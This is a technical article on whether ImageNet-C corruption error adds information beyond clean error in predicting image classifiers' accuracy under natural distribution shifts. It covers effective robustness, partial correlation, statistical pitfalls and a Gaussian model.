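# Corruption error as a predictor of robustness to natural distribution shift, and how much it adds to clean error

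## Corrupted test sets, natural shifts and the question between them

Image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into fixed classes, make more mistakes when the pictures they receive in use differ from those they were trained on. To estimate how many more, researchers often degrade the images in an ordinary test set with software (by adding noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression) and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong. This share is the corruption error. It is easy to measure, and many researchers use it in place of the natural-shift error, which is harder to measure. The natural-shift error is the share the classifier gets wrong among real, unaltered pictures from a different source than the training data. The question is whether corruption error helps predict natural-shift error when the ordinary test error is already known.

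In most comparisons so far, corruption error adds little to clean error as a predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, evaluated more than 31,000 networks that had been pretrained on one large dataset and fine-tuned on new ones. Corruption error and natural-shift error were strongly correlated, but corruption error added no significant information after controlling for clean error. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ready-made classifiers and found that robustness to corruptions was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shifts. The exceptions tend to involve shifts that change the texture or sharpness of a picture. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces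 of Robustness*, found that error under artificial blur tracks error on real blurry photographs. They also found that some training methods that lower corruption error also lower error on paintings and toys, but hardly help with photographs of shopfronts in another country.

### Training data, test data and clean error

A classifier learns from labelled examples, each a picture $x$ paired with its correct class $y$. The usual theory treats these pairs as random draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which fixes how often each kind of picture turns up: which objects, against which backgrounds, under what light, through which cameras. To find out how well the classifier has learned, its makers try it on a test set $S$, a separate batch of labelled examples from the same distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the test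 error of a classifier $f$ as

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This share of mistakes is the clean error, and clean accuracy is one minus it. Clean error estimates the chance of a mistake on a fresh picture from $\mathcal{D}$, and it does so precisely: with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval reaches at most about one percentage point either way.

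That precision holds only while new pictures come from $\mathcal{D}$. If a hospital buys a new scanner, or a company starts selling its product in a country where the shops look different, the pictures now come from another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. The difference is a natural distribution shift when it arises from how people collected real data, with no artificial modification. Natural-shift error is the same formula applied to a test set from $\mathcal{D}'$. Nobody can write down either distribution for photographs, so researchers cannot calculate the effect of a shift in advance and have to collect pictures from the new source and count the errors.

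Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In practice, researchers use its validation set of 50,000 images as the test set.

### What real shifts cost

Counting a model's mistakes requires labels, which people must provide. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) gives unusually concrete figures for the work behind one test set, which measures one kind of shift. The team paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects at home. The workers sent in 95,824 pictures at about a minute and a half each, for about $10 an hour, or some 2,400 hours and $24,000 in wages. The team then checked every picture by hand and threw out about 48% of them, many because workers who did not own the object had photographed a screen. The wage total excludes the cost of the software that told workers how to pose each object.

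Corrupted copies avoid nearly all of this. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, point out that a naturally shifted test set needs new samples and new labels, whereas software can corrupt images that are already labeled. The existing labels still apply, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is blurred. Corruptions are also useful when, as is common, developers don't know what shift to expect and so can't collect the right images.

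### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned the practice into a standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which real cameras produce in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
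- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, from slight to nearly unrecognisable. That makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million test images, which need no new labels. Where possible, the software varies the corruption from image to image, so each picture gets a different pattern of fog, for example.

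Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these 15 corruptions. Earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur is not necessarily robust to another, so a good score on a corruption seen in training could reflect that training more than general robustness. They supply one extra corruption per group for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

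They summarise the 75 results in two scores. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of mistakes that classifier $f$ makes on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error for that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage.

The denominator adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise, averaged over severities, but only 56.5% under brightness changes. Cutting AlexNet's mistakes by a tenth would lower its error by about nine points on impulse noise and fewer than six on brightness, so a plain average would give more weight to the first improvement. Dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption makes the two improvements count equally. AlexNet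 is only a reference point, and another baseline would do, though dividing by the errors of one that got every image wrong would just give the plain average.

Because of the division, mCE measures a network's error relative to AlexNet's, not the share of images it gets wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7. Multiplying its 15 scores by AlexNet's errors and averaging the results gives a plain corruption error of about 61%. An mCE can also exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet.

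A classifier can earn a low mCE simply by being accurate to begin with. The other score, relative mCE, therefore measures how far a classifier falls from its own clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)},$$

again averaged over the 15 types. JPEG compression shows how differently the two scores can behave. ResNet-50 gets about 47% of compressed images wrong against AlexNet's 61%, for a Corruption Error of 77. But ResNet-50 started from a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet from 43.5%, so ResNet-50 lost about 23 points to compression and AlexNet only 17. The relative score is 132. Over all 15 types ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, a little worse than AlexNet's 100.

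Relative mCE is an early, rough attempt to remove clean error from the comparison. Subtracting clean error from corruption error assumes that each extra point of clean error adds exactly one point of corruption error, which may not be true. Both mCE and relative mCE also weight the 15 corruptions equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, but a delivery robot in Bergen and a laboratory microscope encounter very different mixtures of corruptions, so one fixed average cannot match both.

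### The natural-shift test sets

Several test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet each differ from it in their own way, and ImageNetV2 differs the least. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, a similar range of upload dates and the same labelling instructions, and gathered 10,000 new images. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in a sample of that size. How much of the fall reflects harder images is open to dispute. A re-analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, cited in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, corrected for statistical biases in how the images were selected and put the drop at about 3.6 points.

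Barbu and colleagues had workers take the 50,000 photographs in ObjectNet. The images cover 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet, and show objects in random rotations, from random viewpoints and in randomly assigned rooms. The objects are mostly centred and in plain view, yet accuracy on the shared classes drops by 40 to 45 points.

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, deleted those the classifiers recognised, and picked clear, unambiguous images from the rest. For dragonflies, they kept 80 of 81,413 downloads. The final 7,500 images are unmodified, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. However, selecting images that ResNet-50 got wrong affects how other models score. Taori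 and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rises very quickly among models above that level.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain depictions of objects instead of photographs. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes, which ImageNet's original annotators were told to leave out. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images built to match the ImageNet validation set in classes and size. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so similar results on both are not independent findings.

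Two more groups of test sets come with their own training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects tasks in which the shift comes from ordinary use, such as tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data or satellite images from later years. DomainNet contains the same classes in six styles, including photographs, clip art and sketches. Training on one style and testing on another gives 30 possible combinations.

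Few of these differences look like anything in ImageNet-C. A corrupted test set keeps the original photographs, with the same objects, poses and backgrounds, and alters only their pixels. ObjectNet changes the poses and backgrounds without corrupting the images. The case for using corruption error as a stand-in therefore depends on whether classifiers have some general robustness that shows up under both kinds of change, which has to be measured.

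### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers who call corruption error a good guide to real-world performance may mean that it correlates with natural-shift error, that it adds information beyond clean error, or that lowering it lowers natural-shift error. The following results for three classifiers are invented for illustration.

| Classifier | Clean error | Corruption error | Natural-shift error |
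|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| B | 24% | 52% | 36% |
| C | 24% | 44% | 36% |

Corruption error correlates well with natural-shift error in this set of models, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.87 (1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation). But it adds no information here, because clean error already explains the differences in natural-shift error. B and C have the same clean error and the same natural-shift error, although their corruption errors differ by eight points. If C's natural-shift error had been 31%, corruption error would have added information by separating two models that clean error could not.

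Suppose that C did score 31%, and that its makers had trained it on a more varied collection of photographs, which might have lowered both errors. In that case, an engineer could retrain B on noisy images, lower its corruption error from 52% to 44%, and find its natural-shift error still at 36%. Taori and colleagues report something close to this. Error under brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated with error on several natural shifts better than error under most other corruptions did. Yet models trained on those two corruptions showed no substantial effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the shifted data beyond what their clean accuracy would predict.

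Conversely, a larger network may make fewer mistakes of every kind. Corruption error and natural-shift error then fall together, but clean error alone would have predicted the improvement. Researchers can lower corruption error only through a particular method, such as training on noisy images or enlarging the network, so any claim about lowering it is a claim about that method, and methods may differ in whether they help.

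Someone choosing between two finished models already has their clean errors, which take almost no effort to obtain, and needs to know whether corruption error adds information that should change the choice. Based on the table as printed, corruption error would lead them to prefer C over B, and they would gain nothing on the real pictures. They care less about why a measure works, provided it keeps working for models like the ones they are considering.

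Someone designing a training method with corruption error as a target needs to know whether the changes that lower it also lower natural-shift error. They need experiments that change the training and then measure both errors, because a pattern among existing models doesn't establish the effect of changing the training.

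## How to test whether corruption error adds to clean error

Clean accuracy confounds any comparison of corruption error with natural-shift error, because it affects both and can make them rise and fall together even when they have no other connection. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, one model classifies 80% of clean test images and 75% of shifted ones correctly, and a second classifies 90% and 76% correctly. The second is the better choice for shifted images because it is one point more accurate on them. However, that advantage may come entirely from its higher clean accuracy, since it loses 14 points to the shift and the first model loses only 5. To test whether corruption error adds information, a researcher has to remove the part of natural-shift error that clean error accounts for and check whether corruption error explains any of the rest.

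### Effective robustness

Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of a model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model whose clean accuracy is $x$. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

They estimate $\beta$ from only the 78 standard models among the 204 in their collection. If they included the others, any unusually robust models among them would raise the baseline and make their own advantage look smaller. They first transform each accuracy $a$ with the logit function, $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. They then fit a straight line to the transformed points to predict shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, and reverse the transformation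 to get $\beta$ in percentages.

Suppose the shift halves every standard model's odds of being right. (On the logit scale this is a line with slope 1 and intercept $-\log 2$.) A clean accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so $\beta(0.80)$ is 66.7%. A clean accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, so $\beta(0.90)$ is 81.8%. The 80% model has an effective robustness of $75 - 66.7 = 8.3$ points, and the 90% model has $76 - 81.8 = -5.8$. Another baseline would give other values, so we can't determine how robust either model is from the four accuracies alone.

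An intervention can raise a model's effective robustness while making it less accurate on shifted images. Turning the 90% model into the 80% one, for example, would raise effective robustness by 14 points but lower accuracy on the shifted images by one point. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes, and say that a useful intervention should improve both.

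### Why accuracies go on a logit or probit scale

Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's mistakes, while raising it from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of them, though both are five-point steps on the raw scale. Accuracy also cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, so it can follow a straight line only over a limited range, as *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out. The logit and the probit both stretch the two ends of the scale to infinity, and their curves have nearly the same shape. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

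Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which the probit is exactly right. Each image has a difficulty $d$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The classifier gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-d)$. Averaging over all the images gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

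On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on another. A shift that makes the images harder or more varied changes the slope and intercept of the line, but all the models still fall on it.

Real classifiers come close to this. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy scales by $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that a fitted line explains. For ImageNet models on an original and a newly collected test set, $R^2$ was 0.984 with raw accuracies, 0.995 with the probit and 0.996 with the logit.

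Even this small gap matters, because effective robustness is whatever the line fails to explain. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, found that a straight line through raw ImageNet accuracies was off by 4.4 points for at least one model. On ImageNetV2, which repeated the original data collection, the largest effective robustness among Taori and colleagues' high-accuracy models was about 2 points, so a poorly chosen scale could produce an apparent effect twice the size of the largest real one. Mania and Sra also found that two joined straight segments on the raw scale fit almost exactly as well as the probit line. They suspect that the probit's success may be partly luck, in which case a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation based on skill and difficulty.

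A straight line may also fit poorly on every scale. In the NeurIPS reviews of the work by Taori and colleagues, one reviewer doubted that a straight line was the best way to control for accuracy and asked what users should do with a future dataset that it did not fit. Another replied that a bad fit might be a good way to spot an interesting new benchmark. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, later studied data with spurious correlations, which are cues, such as a background, that go with a class in only some of the data. The relation between the accuracies stayed curved even after the probit transformation. Naganuma and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, varied the training algorithm and its settings and also found relations that were not always linear on the probit scale.

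If natural-shift error and corruption error both follow curves against clean error, and a researcher fits a straight line to each, the residuals can be correlated because neither line captures the curvature. Corruption error then seems to add information that a better-fitting curve in clean error would have supplied.

### Partial correlation and added R-squared

Effective robustness describes one model at a time. To judge corruption error as a predictor across a whole set of models, researchers usually use a single number, the partial correlation. They fit a line that predicts natural-shift error from clean error and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. They then fit a second line that predicts corruption error from clean error, and correlate the two sets of residuals. A positive correlation means that models with more corruption error than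 expected from their clean error also tend to have more natural-shift error than expected.

There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations. With $N$ for natural-shift error, $K$ for corruption error and $C$ for clean error,

$$r_{NK\cdot C} = \frac{r_{NK} - r_{NC}\,r_{CK}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NC}^2)(1-r_{CK}^2)}}.$$

The product $r_{NC}\,r_{CK}$ is the correlation that $N$ and $K$ would have if clean error were their only link. A related quantity is the added $R^2$, the rise in explained variation when a regression that already contains clean error gains corruption error as a second predictor:

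$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{NK} - r_{NC}\,r_{CK})^2}{1-r_{CK}^2}.$$

Take an invented set of models in which clean error correlates at 0.80 with natural-shift error, corruption error correlates at 0.75 with natural-shift error, and clean error correlates at 0.90 with corruption error. On its own, 0.75 looks like a strong recommendation for corruption error. But clean error alone would produce a correlation of $0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$, which leaves 0.03 to explain. The partial correlation is

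$$\frac{0.75-0.72}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.19}} = \frac{0.03}{0.262} \approx 0.11.$$

The added $R^2$ is $0.03^2/0.19 \approx 0.005$. Clean error alone explains 64% of the variation in natural-shift error, and adding corruption error raises that to about 64.5%. If natural-shift errors in this set had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions would typically miss by 5.96 points instead of 6.00.

An effect this small is also hard to detect. With 100 models, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.08 to 0.31, and it takes nearly 300 models for the interval to exclude zero. This calculation assumes the models are independent, which is optimistic when dozens of them are variants of the same network.

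Added $R^2$ and partial correlation can differ greatly when clean error is an excellent predictor. Miller and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.996 between clean accuracy and accuracy on ImageNetV2 across 219 models. A second measure could add at most 0.004 to that $R^2$, but its partial correlation could still be as high as 1. Such a measure would be of little use for predicting accuracy, but it might help explain the few models that stray from the line.

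Some analyses take clean error out of natural-shift error only, and correlate the residuals with corruption error as it stands. In the example this gives

$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{1-0.80^2}} = \frac{0.03}{0.6} = 0.05,$$

less than half the partial correlation. Most of the variation in corruption error is still variation in clean error, which by construction cannot correlate with the residuals, and it dilutes the part that can. The factor is $\sqrt{1-r_{CK}^2}$, or 0.44 here. Even if corruption error explained everything that clean error left unexplained, the one-sided score would reach only 0.44. The adjusted scores of Wenzel and colleagues have this form, with rank correlations, so they understate what corruption error adds. When Taori and colleagues compared individual corruptions with natural shifts, they used effective robustness on both sides, which avoids the dilution.

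A partial correlation doesn't show what causes what either. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the same test applies whether the control variable is a confounder, a step in a causal chain or a rival predictor. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the models were produced.

### Accuracy drops that share a term

Many comparisons correlate accuracy drops, instead of residuals, across models. One drop is a model's clean accuracy minus its accuracy on corrupted images, and the other is its clean accuracy minus its accuracy on shifted images. Clean accuracy appears in both drops, which is enough to make them correlate.

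Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, work out the size of the effect for three quantities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ that have nothing to do with each other. Let $\sigma_X^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ be their variances. After $Z$ is subtracted from both of the others, the two differences have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{\sigma_Z^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2\right)\left(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_Z^2\right)}}.$$

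With equal variances this comes to 0.5. In their simulations, larger samples only made the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong value. The effect also appeared in real gene activity data, where subtracting one randomly chosen gene's values from the rest raised the average correlation between random pairs from 0.02 to 0.59. Controlling for $Z$ with a partial correlation brought the simulated values back to about zero. Ratios have the same problem. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that two unrelated quantities divided by a third correlate at around 0.5 if all three are equally variable relative to their means. Dividing both shifted and corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy therefore does not solve the problem.

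The accuracies of real classifiers are far from independent, so we should not expect a correlation of 0.5 for them. Suppose that each extra point of clean accuracy brings $b$ points of shifted accuracy and $k$ points of corrupted accuracy, and that nothing else links shifted and corrupted accuracy. The drops from clean accuracy then contain $(1-b)$ and $(1-k)$ times clean accuracy. If $b$ and $k$ are both above 1 or both below it, the drops correlate positively. If one is above and the other below, they correlate negatively, which could hide a real connection. The shared term creates no correlation only if $b$ or $k$ is exactly 1.

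For the same reason, measuring the drop in accuracy doesn't adjust for clean accuracy. *Recovery after stroke*, which is about patients' scores before and after treatment, gives the standard example, in which the two scores are unrelated and equally variable but the change from the first to the second still correlates at −0.71 with the first. Among classifiers, the least accurate models can look the most robust because they have less accuracy to lose. In the results of Taori and colleagues, two very different models look almost equally robust by this measure. A ResNet-50 trained on images with defocus blur falls 13.7 points, from 31.9% on clean images to 18.2% on corrupted ones, and an EfficientNet-B8, one of the best networks in the collection, falls 13.5 points, from 85.4% to 71.9%.

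### Noise in the measured clean error

A partial correlation controls for clean error as measured on a finite number of images, which differs slightly from the true error rate. Some of the true rate's influence therefore remains, and any second measure that correlates with the true rate can reflect it.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. Across 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a partial correlation of 0.33. A spurious link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation. More data makes these false findings more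 common, because even the slight influence left by an imperfect control can be detected in a large sample.

For a classifier with true error rate $p$, tested on $n$ images, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table shows how this sampling error affects the partial correlation between corruption error and natural-shift error, controlling for clean error, in an invented case where corruption error adds nothing and the correct value is zero. The models have clean errors around 24%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across models. True clean error correlates at 0.80 with natural-shift error and 0.90 with corruption error.

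| Images in the clean test set | Standard error of clean error | Partial correlation from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.19 points | 0.004 |
| 2,530 | 0.85 points | 0.07 |
| 1,109 | 1.28 points | 0.14 |

The problem is negligible with the full ImageNet validation set, but with 1,109 images, noise alone produces a larger partial correlation than the 0.11 in the earlier example. Noise matters more when the models' clean errors are closer together. If those errors had a standard deviation of 2 points and the true correlations stayed the same, the bottom figure would be 0.43.

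The two smaller sizes are those of real test sets. Taori and colleagues use two collections of video frames to study whether a model that recognises one frame also recognises the nearly identical frames around it. For these shifts they measure clean accuracy on the central frames, 1,109 in one collection and 2,530 in the other. But the table probably exaggerates the danger, because all the models are tested on the same images. An unusually hard batch raises every model's error and leaves the differences between models largely intact. When the corrupted images are copies of the same clean ones, the chance selection of images also affects both measures, so corruption error is less able to compensate for the noise in clean error.

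Noise in corruption error or natural-shift error is less misleading than noise in clean error, provided the two are unrelated. It pulls the partial correlation towards zero, which makes a useful measure look redundant.

### The choice of models

Any correlation across models depends on which models the researcher collected, and most obviously on how much their clean error varies. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.11, the raw correlation between corruption error and natural-shift error was 0.75, mostly because the collection included both weak and strong classifiers. If the researcher had kept only models with the same clean error, and the relations between the three errors had stayed the same, the raw correlation would also have been 0.11.

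The partial correlation is less sensitive to that spread, but it depends on how the models were trained. Suppose the researcher adds networks trained on the test corruptions, and that this training lowers only their corruption error. If this doubles the variation in corruption error that clean error leaves unexplained, the partial correlation falls from 0.11 to 0.08. Adding networks whose training lowered both corruption error and natural-shift error would raise the partial correlation. Taori and colleagues exclude standard models when they correlate effective robustness across shifts, so their correlations apply to models with robustness interventions or extra training data.

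The choice of which models to compare can hide the direction of the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied Camelyon17, the tissue-slide task in WILDS, where the shift is a change of hospital. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Among models built on the same pretrained network, higher clean accuracy often went with lower accuracy on the new hospital's slides. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes without that method. The plot then showed a vertical band of models with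 nearly equal clean accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had found for that dataset.

Pooling results from several shifts creates the opposite problem. If one pair of clean and shifted test sets is much harder than another, all the errors are higher for that pair, and the combined plot shows a rising trend even if neither pair has one. Wenzel and colleagues therefore compute each correlation within a single pair of datasets and then average the results.

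If a collection includes models trained on different data, no single test set measures clean error for all of them. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, control for accuracy on several test sets at once, chosen to cover every model's training distribution. Models trained on captioned web images had shown high effective robustness when ImageNet was the only control, but much of that advantage disappeared when the other test sets were added.

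## Theory: when clean error fixes corruption error, and when it does not

A partial correlation shows whether corruption error adds information in one collection of models, but not why it does, or whether it would for other models and shifts. A mathematical model simple enough to solve by hand helps answer both questions. When noise spreads the data equally in every direction, clean error determines corruption error exactly. When noise affects some image features more than others, classifiers with the same clean error can have different corruption errors. That difference helps predict robustness only to natural shifts that damage the same features.

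### Equal noise in every direction

In this model, each picture is a list of numbers, $x$. There are two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The pictures in class $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ computes the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ and outputs $+1$ if the sum is positive and $-1$ otherwise.

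The answer is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right), \qquad m = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Here $m$ is the distance from the centre of either cloud to the decision boundary, the plane where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. Better classifiers have a larger $m$.

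Now add independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every number. The centres stay where they are, but the variance in every direction grows to $\sigma^2+\tau^2$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(m/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2})$. On the probit scale,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}).$$

The factor is the same for every linear classifier, whatever its weights. If $\tau=\sigma$, the factor is about 0.707, so a clean accuracy of 90% (probit 1.282) becomes 81.8% under corruption (probit 0.906), and 95% becomes 87.8%. Corruption error therefore adds nothing to clean error as a predictor of error under any natural shift, however strongly it correlates with that error.

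The common factor would not be visible in accuracy drops, because a classifier with 60% clean accuracy loses 2.9 points to this noise, one with 90% loses 8.2, and one with 99% loses 4.0.

### Noise on a single feature

Suppose a picture has just two features, one measuring the object's shape and the other its texture. They separate the classes equally well and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ within each class. A classifier that uses only shape scores 90% on clean pictures, and so does one that uses only texture. A corruption then adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the texture feature alone. The texture classifier falls to 81.8%, as before, while the shape classifier stays at 90%.

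Corruption error now separates two classifiers that clean error could not. If the new pictures come from cheap cameras that smear fine detail, and this adds the same variance to texture, the shape classifier again scores 90% and the texture classifier 81.8%. The classifier with the lower corruption error is then the better choice. But if the new pictures show objects from odd angles, as ObjectNet does, the extra variance may fall on shape instead. The shape classifier then drops to 81.8% while the texture classifier stays at 90%, so choosing by corruption error gives the less accurate classifier.

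Most classifiers use a mixture of features. The table adds two that do, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on one feature at a time.

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Noise on texture | Noise on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Texture only | 90.0% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Shape and texture equally | 96.5% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Shape twice as much as texture | 95.7% | 94.2% | 90.0% |

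The classifier with equal weights has the best clean accuracy and beats both single-feature classifiers under either kind of noise. A collection of weak and strong classifiers can therefore show a positive correlation between corruption error and natural-shift error, even when the corruption and the shift damage different features. But among classifiers with the same clean accuracy, those that do better with noisy texture do worse with noisy shape, so the correlation is negative after controlling for clean error.

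Averaging over corruptions can hide the difference completely. If a benchmark contained one corruption of each kind, the shape classifier and the texture classifier would both average 85.9%, and their scores on each corruption would be more informative than the average.

The weights in the bottom row are best for pictures with noisy texture, so training on such pictures would push a classifier towards them. Compared with equal weights, they raise accuracy under this corruption from 93.1% to 94.2% but lower it under noisy shape from 93.1% to 90.0%. So lowering corruption error can raise natural-shift error.

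### The theorem of Miller and colleagues

Miller and colleagues proved a more general result, in which the shift can also move the centres of the clouds. They start from the same two round clouds in $d$ dimensions and let the shifted data have

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

The number $\alpha$ stretches or shrinks the distance between the centres and $\gamma$ does the same to the spread. The vector $\Delta$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, and $\beta$ sets how far the centres move along it. The theorem covers linear classifiers whose weights do not depend on $\Delta$, which includes any classifier trained only on the original data. For each such classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

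$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Shifted accuracy therefore lies close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ on the probit scale. The earlier example, with noise in every direction, is the special case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=\sqrt{1+\tau^2/\sigma^2}$, where shifted accuracy lies exactly on the line.

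The proof uses the fact that the random movement $\Delta$ changes a classifier's accuracy only through its component along the classifier's weights, $\theta^\top\Delta/\|\theta\|$. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this component is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with 100,000 dimensions and a slope of 0.7. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy should then score about 81.5% on the shifted data, and the theorem gives a range of 77.7% to 84.9% with 95% confidence. The linear classifiers they trained followed the predicted line. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not linear and are not covered by the theorem. The guarantee weakens quickly in fewer dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 colour picture, and the other settings unchanged,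 the range would be 55% to 95%. The theorem shows how a line can arise, but it can't guarantee one for real pictures.

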